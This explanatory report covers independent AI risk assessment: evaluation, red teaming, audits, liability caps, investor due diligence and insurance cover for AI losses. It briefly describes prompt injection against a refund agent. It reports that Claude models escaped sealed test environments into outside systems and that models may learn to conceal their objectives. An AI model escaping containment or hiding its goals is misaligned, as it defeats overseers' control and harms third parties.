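# Independent AI Risk Assessment: Who Buys It, What It Checks, and Whether It Reduces Incidents

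## What an independent AI risk assessment is

An independent AI risk assessment is an examination of an AI system, or of a company that builds or uses one, by an outside body that did not build the system and does not sell or use it. The assessor may attack the system to see how it fails, review the company's records, or check the company's claims. Customers, investors, insurers and governments rely on the result when deciding whether to buy, fund, insure or allow something they have no good way to inspect themselves.

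The practice is young and mostly voluntary. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document at the White House promising, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Most of the signatories are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of risk for outsiders to examine at such companies: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Several of the co-authors work for assessors or for the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a stake in more auditing. Their definitions are still useful, but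 their hopes for what audits will achieve call for more caution.

Most organisations meet these risks as deployers, companies that use someone else's model. For example, a hypothetical retailer is considering a customer-service agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools instead of only answering questions. The agent would read customers' email and issue refunds. A software vendor sells the agent and builds it on a frontier developer's model. The retailer has seen a good demonstration, but it hasn't seen how the agent handles a forged receipt or a prompt injection, such as an email with a hidden instruction to refund every order since January.

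### Evaluation, red teaming, audit, certification

Assessment is the broadest term. It covers both a consultant spending a day interviewing the vendor's engineers and a laboratory spending a month attacking the agent.

An evaluation measures how a system behaves on set tasks or under attack. Researchers typically give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. A laboratory could feed the retailer's agent 1,000 sample emails and count the refunds it wrongly approved. The result is a number, and somebody still has to decide whether it is good enough.

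Red teaming is evaluation by people who play the attacker and look for any weakness, without a fixed list. It is modeled on penetration testing, in which companies hire people to try to break into their computer systems. Brundage and colleagues describe how these testers chain small weaknesses together into a serious one. A red-teamer would send the agent a hidden instruction, reword it when the agent refused, try a fake message from the store manager, and keep going until the agent paid.

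An audit compares a system, a company or a claim with criteria stated beforehand and ends in a finding. Suppose a vendor promises that a human approves every refund over $200. An auditor would check a sample of those refunds and report whether a human approved them. A company that promises very little passes such a check easily, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well as to their own claims.

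ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO, the international standards organisation, writes standards but does not issue certificates. The vendor might hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. That certificate would cover the vendor's management on a given date, and a buyer could not learn from it how many bad refunds the agent pays out. No certificate is a contractual or legal guarantee, according to a note in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work.

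People in the field use these terms inconsistently. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains that "AI audit" can mean either a review of a company's governance or a test for biased outcomes. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for a check of outcomes, mostly after launch, and uses "assurance" for work that also examines how a company built the system and helps improve it. Brundage's group uses "audit" for both. A retailer offered an AI audit therefore has to ask what the auditor will examine and against which criteria.

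### Who does the checking

The ISO/IEC vocabulary also sorts checks into first-party, second-party and third-party. A first-party check is the provider's own. A second-party check is done by someone with an interest in using the product, such as a customer. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The category depends on who controls the check, even if someone else carries it out. If the vendor hires a consultant and directs the work, the check is still first-party. If a laboratory tests the agent on the retailer's behalf and under the retailer's control, the check is second-party. Investors in a product are grouped with the provider, and a regulator acting for consumers is grouped with the customer.

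Some work called third-party assessment is close to internal assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists three things that outsiders do for its members: confirm the developer's own assessments, test the model by different methods, and supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A specialist who designs a test to the developer's specifications is hard to distinguish from a consultant on the developer's own team. Kim and colleagues use a looser definition, counting as third-party anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include a colleague from another department.

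Each possible assessor has a disadvantage. The vendor's engineers know where the weak points are, but they also have a launch date to meet, and Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. The retailer knows its own refund rules and fraudsters, but sees only as much of the agent as the vendor shows it. Outsiders have the least reason to want a good result, but they often see the least of the system. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as ordinary users.

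### Four roles, often fewer parties

Every assessment involves four roles. The assessor examines the assessed company's system or practices. The payer funds the assessment. The buyer relies on the result to make a decision, whether or not it is also the payer.

One party can hold two of these roles. A vendor that commissions a test to show its customers is both assessed company and payer, an arrangement called issuer-pays. A retailer that commissions the test is both payer and buyer. Anthropic's dealings include rarer combinations. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly fund the consultancy Accenture to examine it from the inside. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would make the assessor the payer. And since a developer uses test results to decide on its own releases,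 Anthropic is to some extent a buyer as well.

Other ties between an assessor and an AI company can matter as much as the fee. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that assessors who work inside an AI company should have no other significant business with it.

### Why the seller's word is not enough

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows things about the product that the other side cannot check. The vendor has seen every failed trial of its agent, while the retailer has seen only the demonstration. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) explained how this can affect a market, using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). An owner learns over time how good a car is, but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. At that price,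 the owners of good cars would rather keep them.

In his numerical version, the result is more drastic, and no car sells at any price. Car quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so both would gain from a sale at any price in between. But buyers cannot see x, so there is one price, p, for all cars, and only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, so the average car is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. At a price of 1, buyers would pay no more than 0.75. If the price falls to 0.75, the better of the remaining cars leave the market, and buyers would then pay only about 0.56. If everyone could see the quality, every car could be sold, provided the buyers had the money.

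Used-car markets exist even though buyers cannot easily judge quality, and Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates as institutions that counter this problem. Writing about schools, he added that the certifier must be credible. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in frontier AI, where careful developers bear the cost of their care, less careful ones can make similar claims at lower cost, and customers who cannot tell the difference will not pay extra for that care.

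The comparison is imperfect because Akerlof's owner knows the car, whereas an AI developer may not know how its system will behave in a new setting. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results mean much outside the settings of the test. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what its outside evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. That would remove the asymmetry but would not reveal what neither of them knows, so a good assessor has to discover new information as well as pass on what the developer already knows.

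Two more terms describe how hidden information undermines deals, especially insurance. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of a mistake and cannot watch. If an insurer repaid every wrongful refund, the retailer would have less reason to keep a human checking the large ones. Adverse selection is the tendency of a deal offered on equal terms to attract the worst risks, because they benefit most from it. Akerlof used it to explain why people over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance. As the premium rose, those who still bought it were increasingly the ones who expected to need it. An assessment before the policy starts can help with adverse selection, but moral hazard requires another assessment while the policy runs.

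### The assessors

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, and NAAIMES (2026), the international network of such institutes, has written guidance for other evaluators. Nonprofit assessors include Transluce and METR, and METR staff now have access at Anthropic much like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Security companies apply attackers' skills; Irregular, for example, evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Audit and compliance firms, such as BABL AI and A-LIGN, come from the older trade of checking organisations against standards. These kinds of work overlap. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, and one of them, Apollo Research, specialises in testing but is acting as an auditor there, because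 its task is to check four stated claims (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of this work, because governments struggle to hire and keep experts. They would rather have private bodies do the assessments and governments oversee those bodies.

### Five routes to fewer incidents

An independent assessment reduces incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it, only if someone acts differently because of the result or because they expect one. An assessment can also make incidents more likely. Financial auditors have long struggled with a public that takes an audit as proof that there is no fraud, and a retailer that receives a reassuring report on its AI system may similarly drop its own precautions. An assessment could help in five ways.

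1. Faults are found and repaired. The laboratory shows that a hidden instruction triggers refunds, and the vendor fixes the agent before a thief tries it. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American institutes found safety issues in models that developers then addressed before release. This route is the easiest to document, because each finding leaves a record. A repair prevents an incident, though, only if somebody would have run into the fault, and only if the fix survives the next update.

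2. Companies improve because a check is coming. A vendor that expects an attack on its agent in spring may put a cap on refunds in winter. Brundage's group thinks that developers may respond in this way, but offers no measurement. A count of findings would miss the effect entirely, since the work happens before the assessor arrives and a clean report may be its best outcome. The risk is that companies prepare for the test and neglect the danger behind it.

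3. Buyers avoid worse systems. The retailer compares two agents and takes the one that paid fewer fraudulent claims. For that it needs results it can compare, and Fathom found that assessors usually work out their criteria with each client afresh, so that no two firms' results line up. The losing vendor may also sell its agent to a shop that asks no questions, and then the incident has only moved.

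4. Prices reward safer systems. An insurer that trusts an assessment can charge less for a well-guarded agent, and the vendor or the retailer then saves money by being careful, even where no sale hangs on it. The insurer needs reliable and standardised data to do this. Some insurers, faced with risks they cannot yet characterise, exclude AI harms altogether, and a company without cover has no premium to reduce.

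5. A release is stopped. The retailer reads the findings and does not launch, or a developer postpones a model. The decision usually lies with the company, because unless a law provides otherwise an assessor can only advise, and in the voluntary arrangements at the large AI companies, as Tom's Guide notes, the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, investigate and publish. Stopping a release also does nothing about harm that happens before one. In 2026 Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off, and got into the real systems of outside organisations, in the course of the testing itself.

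## When enterprises and investors have reason to pay for one

An assessment is worth paying for only if at least one possible result would change what the buyer does. The hypothetical retailer might launch the refund agent if the laboratory finds nothing serious, require human approval of refunds over $50 if hidden instructions get through, and drop the agent if it keeps paying out on forged receipts. But if the retailer has already signed for two years, announced a launch date and spent its budget, it will launch whatever the laboratory reports. The report may then be useful only for showing to a client or an insurer who would decide differently after reading it.

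The retailer should also ask whether it needs an outsider to answer this. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, drew on 15 interviews with British government representatives and industry suppliers. They found that organisations with strong technical staff mostly tested AI themselves, while those without relied on contractors. One intelligence organisation bought external tools only for certain specialist tests. The police, by contrast, outsourced accuracy and bias testing of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which hired a private company. Most retailers are closer to the police than to the intelligence organisation in their ability to test AI themselves.

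### Vendors pay little when the agent fails

Under a typical contract, the vendor pays very little for damage its agent causes a retailer. According to Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, a guide from an American law firm, most AI vendor agreements cap the vendor's total liability at 12 months of fees. The cap includes indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from, for example, a copyright claim. If the retailer pays $100,000 a year and an incident costs it $2 million, it can recover at most $100,000. It may recover even less, because vendors often exclude lost profits, reputational damage and regulatory penalties, and because the vendor's own insurance may not cover AI failures.

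The 12-month cap is common but not universal. State of AI, an unsigned website, reports second-hand that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, typically at 12 months of fees. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) has older but more detailed data on software contracts generally. Of vendors' standard forms, 97% limited liability, and 51% of those set the limit at 12 months of fees. After negotiation, the parties settled on that amount in 39% of cases and on a larger defined amount in roughly 30%. A customer with bargaining power can therefore often do better, but even a cap of three years' fees would leave the retailer with $1.7 million of the loss.

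AI vendors also promise less about what their products will do. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* describes a study in which only 17% of AI contracts included a vendor warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary online software.

Vendors have reasons to limit their liability. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) explains that an AI system's output varies, depends partly on the customer's inputs, and can do damage because the customer skipped an agreed human review. Vendors also argue that open-ended liability is out of proportion to their fees. The retailer's case supports this argument, because with a 5% yearly chance of a $2 million incident, full liability would cost the vendor $100,000 a year on average, which is its entire fee.

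As a result, though, the vendor knows the agent best but has little money at stake. With the cap, the same risk costs the vendor $5,000 a year on average and the retailer $95,000. The vendor may still care about its reputation, but the retailer has far more reason to pay someone to look for rare and expensive faults. The retailer can also use the findings in negotiation. Honigman advises customers to insist on specific accuracy thresholds, and the retailer can propose one based on a laboratory's measured rate of wrongly approved refunds.

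### What a $60,000 assessment has to achieve

Published prices for outside assessments are hard to find. The nearest figure, from State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, is $30,000 to $50,000 for the minimum governance programme that would satisfy a large customer. That covers a company's own policies and records, not an outside test, and the source is weak. The $60,000 price in this example is therefore an assumption, as are the 5% chance and the $2 million loss.

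Leaving aside the small sum that the vendor might pay, the retailer loses 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, in an average year. If the assessment is to pay for itself within a year through fewer incidents alone, it has to prevent $60,000 of that, so it has to cut the chance of an incident by 60%, from 5% to 2%. In general, the necessary cut is the price of the assessment divided by the average yearly loss. It depends heavily on the guesses behind that loss:

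| Yearly chance of an incident | Cost of the incident | Average yearly loss | Cut in the chance that repays $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | $20,000 | None is large enough |
| 5% | $2 million | $100,000 | 60% |
| 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | 30% |
| 5% | $10 million | $500,000 | 12% |

The retailer doesn't know which row it is in, and insurers would struggle to tell it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the frequency of losses among the things insurers cannot yet estimate well enough for generative AI.

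A 60% cut is hard to achieve. If the laboratory finds three of every four faults that would have caused an incident, and four of every five repairs hold, the chance of an incident falls by 60% (0.75 × 0.8) and the retailer only breaks even. If the repairs cost $20,000, the necessary cut rises to 80%. If they last two years, the 60% needed before repair costs falls to 30% a year, though the vendor may undo them by replacing the underlying model in the spring.

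The retailer should also compare the assessment with cheaper precautions. Suppose requiring an employee to approve every large refund lowers the annual chance of a $2 million incident from 5% to 2%. The remaining risk costs $40,000 a year on average, so a $60,000 assessment cannot pay for itself within a year by reducing it. The case for an assessment is strongest when such a limit would defeat the purpose of the agent, or when nobody knows which limit is needed. A company that could not survive a $2 million loss may also reasonably pay more than the average loss suggests, as people do when they insure a house.

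### Contracts won and premiums saved

An assessment can bring a return through new business and lower insurance premiums as well as through fewer incidents. Suppose the retailer also runs customer service for smaller brands, and one of them, worth $30,000 a year in profit, will sign only after seeing an outside assessment. Suppose too that an insurer takes $10,000 off the retailer's premium. Then only $20,000 has to come from fewer incidents, and a 20% cut in the chance of an incident is enough.

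Both sums are easy to overstate. The contract should be included only if the brand would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and many customers may settle for a completed questionnaire. The premium saving is still largely hypothetical. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, describes lower premiums for assessed companies as the right long-term model, and Wahl's employer, Armilla, sells AI insurance. An assessment also wins business only if customers can tell a good one from a bad one, so the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that a market-led approach would need shared definitions and practices, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*.

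The vendor has the better commercial case for buying an assessment. If it sells the agent to 20 retailers, it can spread one $60,000 assessment across them at $3,000 each. For a customer with the retailer's risk, a 3% cut in the chance of a loss covers that share. The vendor can also recover the whole price from one extra sale. But it gains from sales, not avoided losses, so it profits more from a reassuring report than from a thorough one. A test of the standard product would also miss the retailer's refund rules and connections to other software, where some of the faults may be.

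### What investors can lose

For an investor, the result must also be able to change a decision, such as whether to invest, at what price or on what terms. Four kinds of loss matter most, and an assessment helps more with some than with others.

Lawsuits are the most visible risk. CSIS cites data showing that cumulative US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and Honigman puts the total at more than 700 by early 2025. The company pays whatever insurance doesn't cover, and its shareholders bear the cost. Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, and OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. More than 23% of the litigation involves copyright and other intellectual property claims, though, and a stress test of a model's behavior reveals little about them. An investor worried about those claims needs an audit of the records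 on where the training data came from.

A company can lose customers because of regulation or politics even if its product works. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Testing the models would not have predicted the dispute, which was about the terms of use.

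A company may also have to halt a product. Anthropic told investors that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and may then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). A test before release is directly relevant to this risk, but it cannot address a related one Anthropic disclosed, that another developer's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation (Mint, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

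Finally, a company may exaggerate what its AI does or how safe it is, and investors who relied on the claim may sue when they learn the truth. Some directors' liability policies now exclude such lawsuits. An audit is well suited to this problem because the auditor can check what the company has already said against records.

### What investors can see before they commit

In a private funding round, an investor can ask questions and refuse to invest if the answers are poor. The *AI Due Diligence Framework* (2026) from UT Ventures, the University of Tennessee's venture arm, has investors ask whether customers have met AI errors in production and what the company did about them, but the company supplies the answers. Orrick's *A Practical Guide for German Startups Raising International Venture Capital Part 1* (2026) reports that investors and acquirers now look harder at how start-ups manage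 AI risk. According to the outline in Part 2 (2026), Part 1 also presents the new AI warranties in the British and American venture capital associations' model contracts. A warranty gives the investor a claim if a promise turns out to be false, but the claim is worth little if the start-up has run out of money, and the investor still has not seen a test of the AI system.

Buyers in a merger are better placed to get an independent assessment. An acquirer can ask for logs, code and time with engineers before it signs, and it has strong reason to because it takes on the target's problems along with its products. Orrick says investors and buyers in the first wave of AI deals often struggled to settle on a price and sometimes resorted to complicated price adjustments. An outside test of the target's main product could replace some of the guesswork in pricing.

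Investors in a public share sale mostly depend on the prospectus. Anthropic's sale in November 2026 shows that a company may disclose a great deal while buyers of its shares have little power. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the October filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Anthropic wrote that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly, and that it might become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended as they learn to conceal their objectives. An investor who takes this seriously has good reason to want outside evidence, but outside assessors may find the measurement just as hard.

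Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, review such filings and can ask a company to clarify its accounting, support its business claims or say more about its risks. Anthropic made five confidential amendments before the public filing, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The review covers disclosure and does not test AI models. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the prospectus accurate or adequate.

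The new shareholders also cannot require an assessment by vote, because the filing shows that a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and a separate trust elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but wants other limits on development to apply to the whole industry.

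The 93 pages of warnings did not deter buyers. Anthropic raised $81 billion, about half of the institutional accounts that wanted shares got none, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Investors might have paid even more without the warnings, but a fund that insisted on an outside assessment before buying would have been easy to replace.

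### Few investors have asked

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that due diligence, insurance, auditing and procurement can steer AI companies alongside regulation. For due diligence to do this, investors must demand evidence that the company did not write itself, and there are few documented cases of this from 2025 and 2026. They mostly ask for disclosure. Before Anthropic's IPO, an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to check the filing for safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, and to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow product releases. The possibility of slower releases gives some shareholders a reason to want less scrutiny.

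Votes at company meetings are the best record of what shareholders want. Majority Action (2026), a group that campaigns for more active investors, counts 18 AI-related shareholder proposals voted on in the United States in 2025. Eight won more than 20% of the independent vote, and five won more than 30%. That is substantial support for a new subject, but few of the proposals may have concerned assessment. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (2025) lists topics including board oversight, child safety, water use and climate targets, but not independent testing of AI systems. Investors can compare listed companies using the data behind AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), but the data describe how companies govern AI, not how their systems perform.

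### Why demand is weak

Enterprises are not buying much independent assessment either. Karner and colleagues cite an estimate that AI assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024. That modest figure overstates the market for independent assessment, because their description of assurance includes consulting, training and software tools, and AI developers are among the sellers.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies, researchers and civil society groups, has studied the problem most directly. Its *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that regulation, liability or market expectations drive demand. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* gives the Partnership's four reasons why these have not yet done so: regulators have not made clear what they expect, and companies know little about what independent assessors offer, know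 little about the risks of new systems, and fear exposing proprietary technology. Wahl's summary of the same study adds that developers have their own testing teams.

At a workshop that the Partnership helped to run in Glasgow, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps. When asked how to raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, for example through incident reporting. Assessors there also said that monitoring after launch is the service customers request least. Most attendees were interested in assurance, so the poll is better evidence of frustration within the trade than of what companies that don't buy assurance think.

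The Partnership starts from the view that demand for assessments falls short of their value, but the break-even calculation suggests that some companies don't buy one because it isn't worth the price to them. A company with a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million incident has good reason to decline a $60,000 assessment, even if it understands the risk well. Better information would help companies in the lower rows of the table see that they belong there, but it would also confirm other companies' decisions not to buy. A lower price would change more minds, and so would a customer or insurer that rewarded the result. The Partnership does not expect insurers to do this soon, because they are waiting for many of the same things that assessors lack.

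## What insurers check before they cover AI losses

An underwriter, who decides whether an insurer accepts a risk and what it charges, starts with the hypothetical retailer's average yearly loss, which was $100,000 at a 5% chance of a $2 million incident. The underwriter adds business costs and a margin for profit and error, say $50,000 in total, and asks for a yearly premium of $150,000. The retailer would probably refuse, because it pays only $100,000 a year for the agent. If the underwriter could see that this retailer's real risk was 1%, the same calculation would give a premium of $70,000.

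The calculation is simple, but underwriters have little data on AI losses to put into it. Insurers normally learn from past claims how often things go wrong and what they cost. For AI, CSIS cites losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Between them is the $25 million that fraudsters took from the engineering firm Arup using deepfakes of its executives. CSIS treats these as one kind of failure, which is a stretch because Arup's loss did not come from a fault in its own AI, and a copyright settlement has little in common with a discount invented by Air Canada's chatbot. There are still too few losses of any one kind to calculate an average, and only the Air Canada case looks much like the retailer's.

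Insurers also need losses to be independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 5% chance of a $2 million loss in a given year. On average, 50 have a loss and the insurer pays $100 million. If the losses are independent, their number has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so it will fall between 36 and 64 in roughly 95 years out of 100. At 64 losses the insurer pays $128 million, which premiums of $150 million would cover. The calculation fails if all the retailers' AI agents run on one model, because a fault in that model could cause many losses at once.

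Finally, the underwriter has to know how the customer uses AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025. According to CSIS, the survey found that insurers collect little data on customers' use of AI and cannot always tell whether a customer uses it at all. The retailer could write "AI customer-service tool" on an application form whether its agent only recites opening hours or pays refunds unsupervised.

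### The nine criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published what is now the usual checklist for whether private insurers can take on a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applies the checklist to generative AI. It uses three grades: minimal challenges, some challenges, and a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models.

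| Criterion | Concern about generative AI | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Without systematic validation, nobody can tell whether failures are random | No |
| Maximum possible loss | Faulty code could disrupt services widely, and a fault may persist for a long time | Yes |
| Average loss | Misinformation or regulatory fines can make a typical incident expensive | Yes |
| Loss frequency | Data are scarce now, but there should be enough losses to study in the medium term | No |
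| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how customers manage them | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps beyond what small firms can afford | No |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Insurers hesitate to offer large amounts of cover | No |
| Consistency with public policy | Harmful or biased output may make policymakers wary of some policies | No |
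| Legal permissibility | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | No |

CSIS finds that five of the six criteria without a violation still present some challenges and one presents minimal challenges. Its opening summary lists loss frequency as a violated criterion instead of average loss, but its detailed discussion lists average loss, as the Geneva Association's report does. The difference matters because a good register of incidents would mostly solve a frequency problem, but an insurer with a perfect count of incidents may still be unable to estimate what the next one will cost.

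Jia and colleagues describe these verdicts as subjective and open to debate. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, used a shortened version of the same checklist and reached more favourable conclusions. They rate hallucination, an AI system's confident false statements, as meeting every criterion, partly because a policy limit caps what the insurer can lose on a claim. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because Jia and colleagues judged generative AI as a whole, including deepfake fraud and errors in medical diagnosis, while Leung and colleagues judged each peril separately. An underwriter assessing the retailer's agent would be taking something closer to the second approach, and a daily cap on refunds would settle much of the question about the maximum loss.

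Information asymmetry is the market failure that independent assessment can do most to reduce. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers make model audits, outside certificates and reporting duties conditions of a policy. They also found possible signs of adverse selection in their survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance, since companies that had suffered severe AI failures were more eager to buy cover. An outside test would help an insurer tell which of these companies had fixed the problem.

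### Exclusions

Many business policies date from before generative AI and don't mention it. Such a policy may still pay for an AI loss because nothing in it excludes one, which insurers call silent cover. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from silent cover, according to a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry call its warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. Still, in the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium and large companies believed they already had cover for generative AI, and many of them were presumably relying on policies that don't mention it.

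Insurers have begun to write exclusions, clauses that remove AI losses from cover. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published six generative AI exclusion forms. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover under a general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job and may have no cover if that estimate contributes to a later claim.

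Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 exclusion records in state filings through July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The count is by state, so an insurer that files in 30 states presumably appears 30 times. According to CSIS, the technology news site The Information reported on April 23, 2026 that state insurance regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses.

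A regulator's approval only permits an insurer to use the clause. AIG obtained approval but says it has no current plans to use the clause. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer in the same article expects insurers to adopt some form of exclusion rapidly, but thinks some will hold back and charge extra for the risk instead, because customers who use AI everywhere would find policies with exclusions unattractive. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

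Some insurers have gone further than the standard forms. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the retailer could lose its cover for a lawsuit just because the customer alleged that AI was involved.

For the refund agent, though, the standard exclusion matters less than headlines suggest, because general liability insurance never covered money that the retailer gave away by mistake. It pays when the retailer injures someone, damages their property or defames them, so the exclusion would matter if the agent advised a customer to mix cleaning products that are dangerous together. Refund losses belong with crime or cyber insurance, where the wording is unclear. Leung and colleagues point out that a cyber policy may pay only for "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and insurers and customers can argue over whether a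 hidden instruction in an email counts. The thief emailed an address meant to receive email, and the agent had full authority to pay. The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents as well, so insurers may explicitly exclude refund losses like this one.

### Cover that depends on a check

A small group of specialists sells AI cover openly. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats. Where a product's public material addressed a threat, the threat was described as covered in 53% of cases, excluded in 20% and left unclear in the rest. Much of the evidence was marketing material, so they treat the 53% as an upper limit. What the specialist insurers check depends on which events trigger a payout under their policies.

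Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold its aiSure product since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse, without anyone having to sue. The insured party is often a vendor that has guaranteed the performance to its own customers. According to the Geneva Association (2026), Munich Re's experts first examine the system, and the price reflects its error rate.

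Suppose the vendor guarantees that the agent will wrongly approve no more than 2% of refund requests, and Munich Re insures the guarantee. The agent handles 100,000 requests a year, and the average refund is $40. (The figures and the payment formula are invented.)

- At an error rate of 3.5%, the agent wrongly approves 3,500 refunds. That is 1,500 more than the guarantee allows, and the policy pays 1,500 × $40 = $60,000.
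- At 1.9%, the retailer loses 1,900 × $40 = $76,000 and the policy pays nothing.
- A thief persuades the agent to make 200 refunds of $10,000 each and takes $2 million. Those 200 requests are only 0.2% of the total, so an agent that otherwise errs 1.5% of the time finishes the year at 1.7%. The policy again pays nothing.

Such a policy therefore suits routine errors, which an insurer can measure in advance on a large sample. It would protect the retailer poorly against the rare, expensive incident that worries it most, unless the parties also set a threshold for the value of wrongful refunds.

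Armilla covers a wider range of failures, including hallucinations, underperformance and breaches of regulation, up to $25 million per customer. It is a managing general agent, which means it designs policies and selects customers for the insurers who carry the losses. Its backers are Chaucer, a syndicate at the Lloyd's insurance market, and Axis Capital. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a model for vulnerabilities before agreeing to cover it, and checks the customer's risk management against international standards. It avoids medical diagnostics and mental health applications altogether. Its head of AI policy described a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

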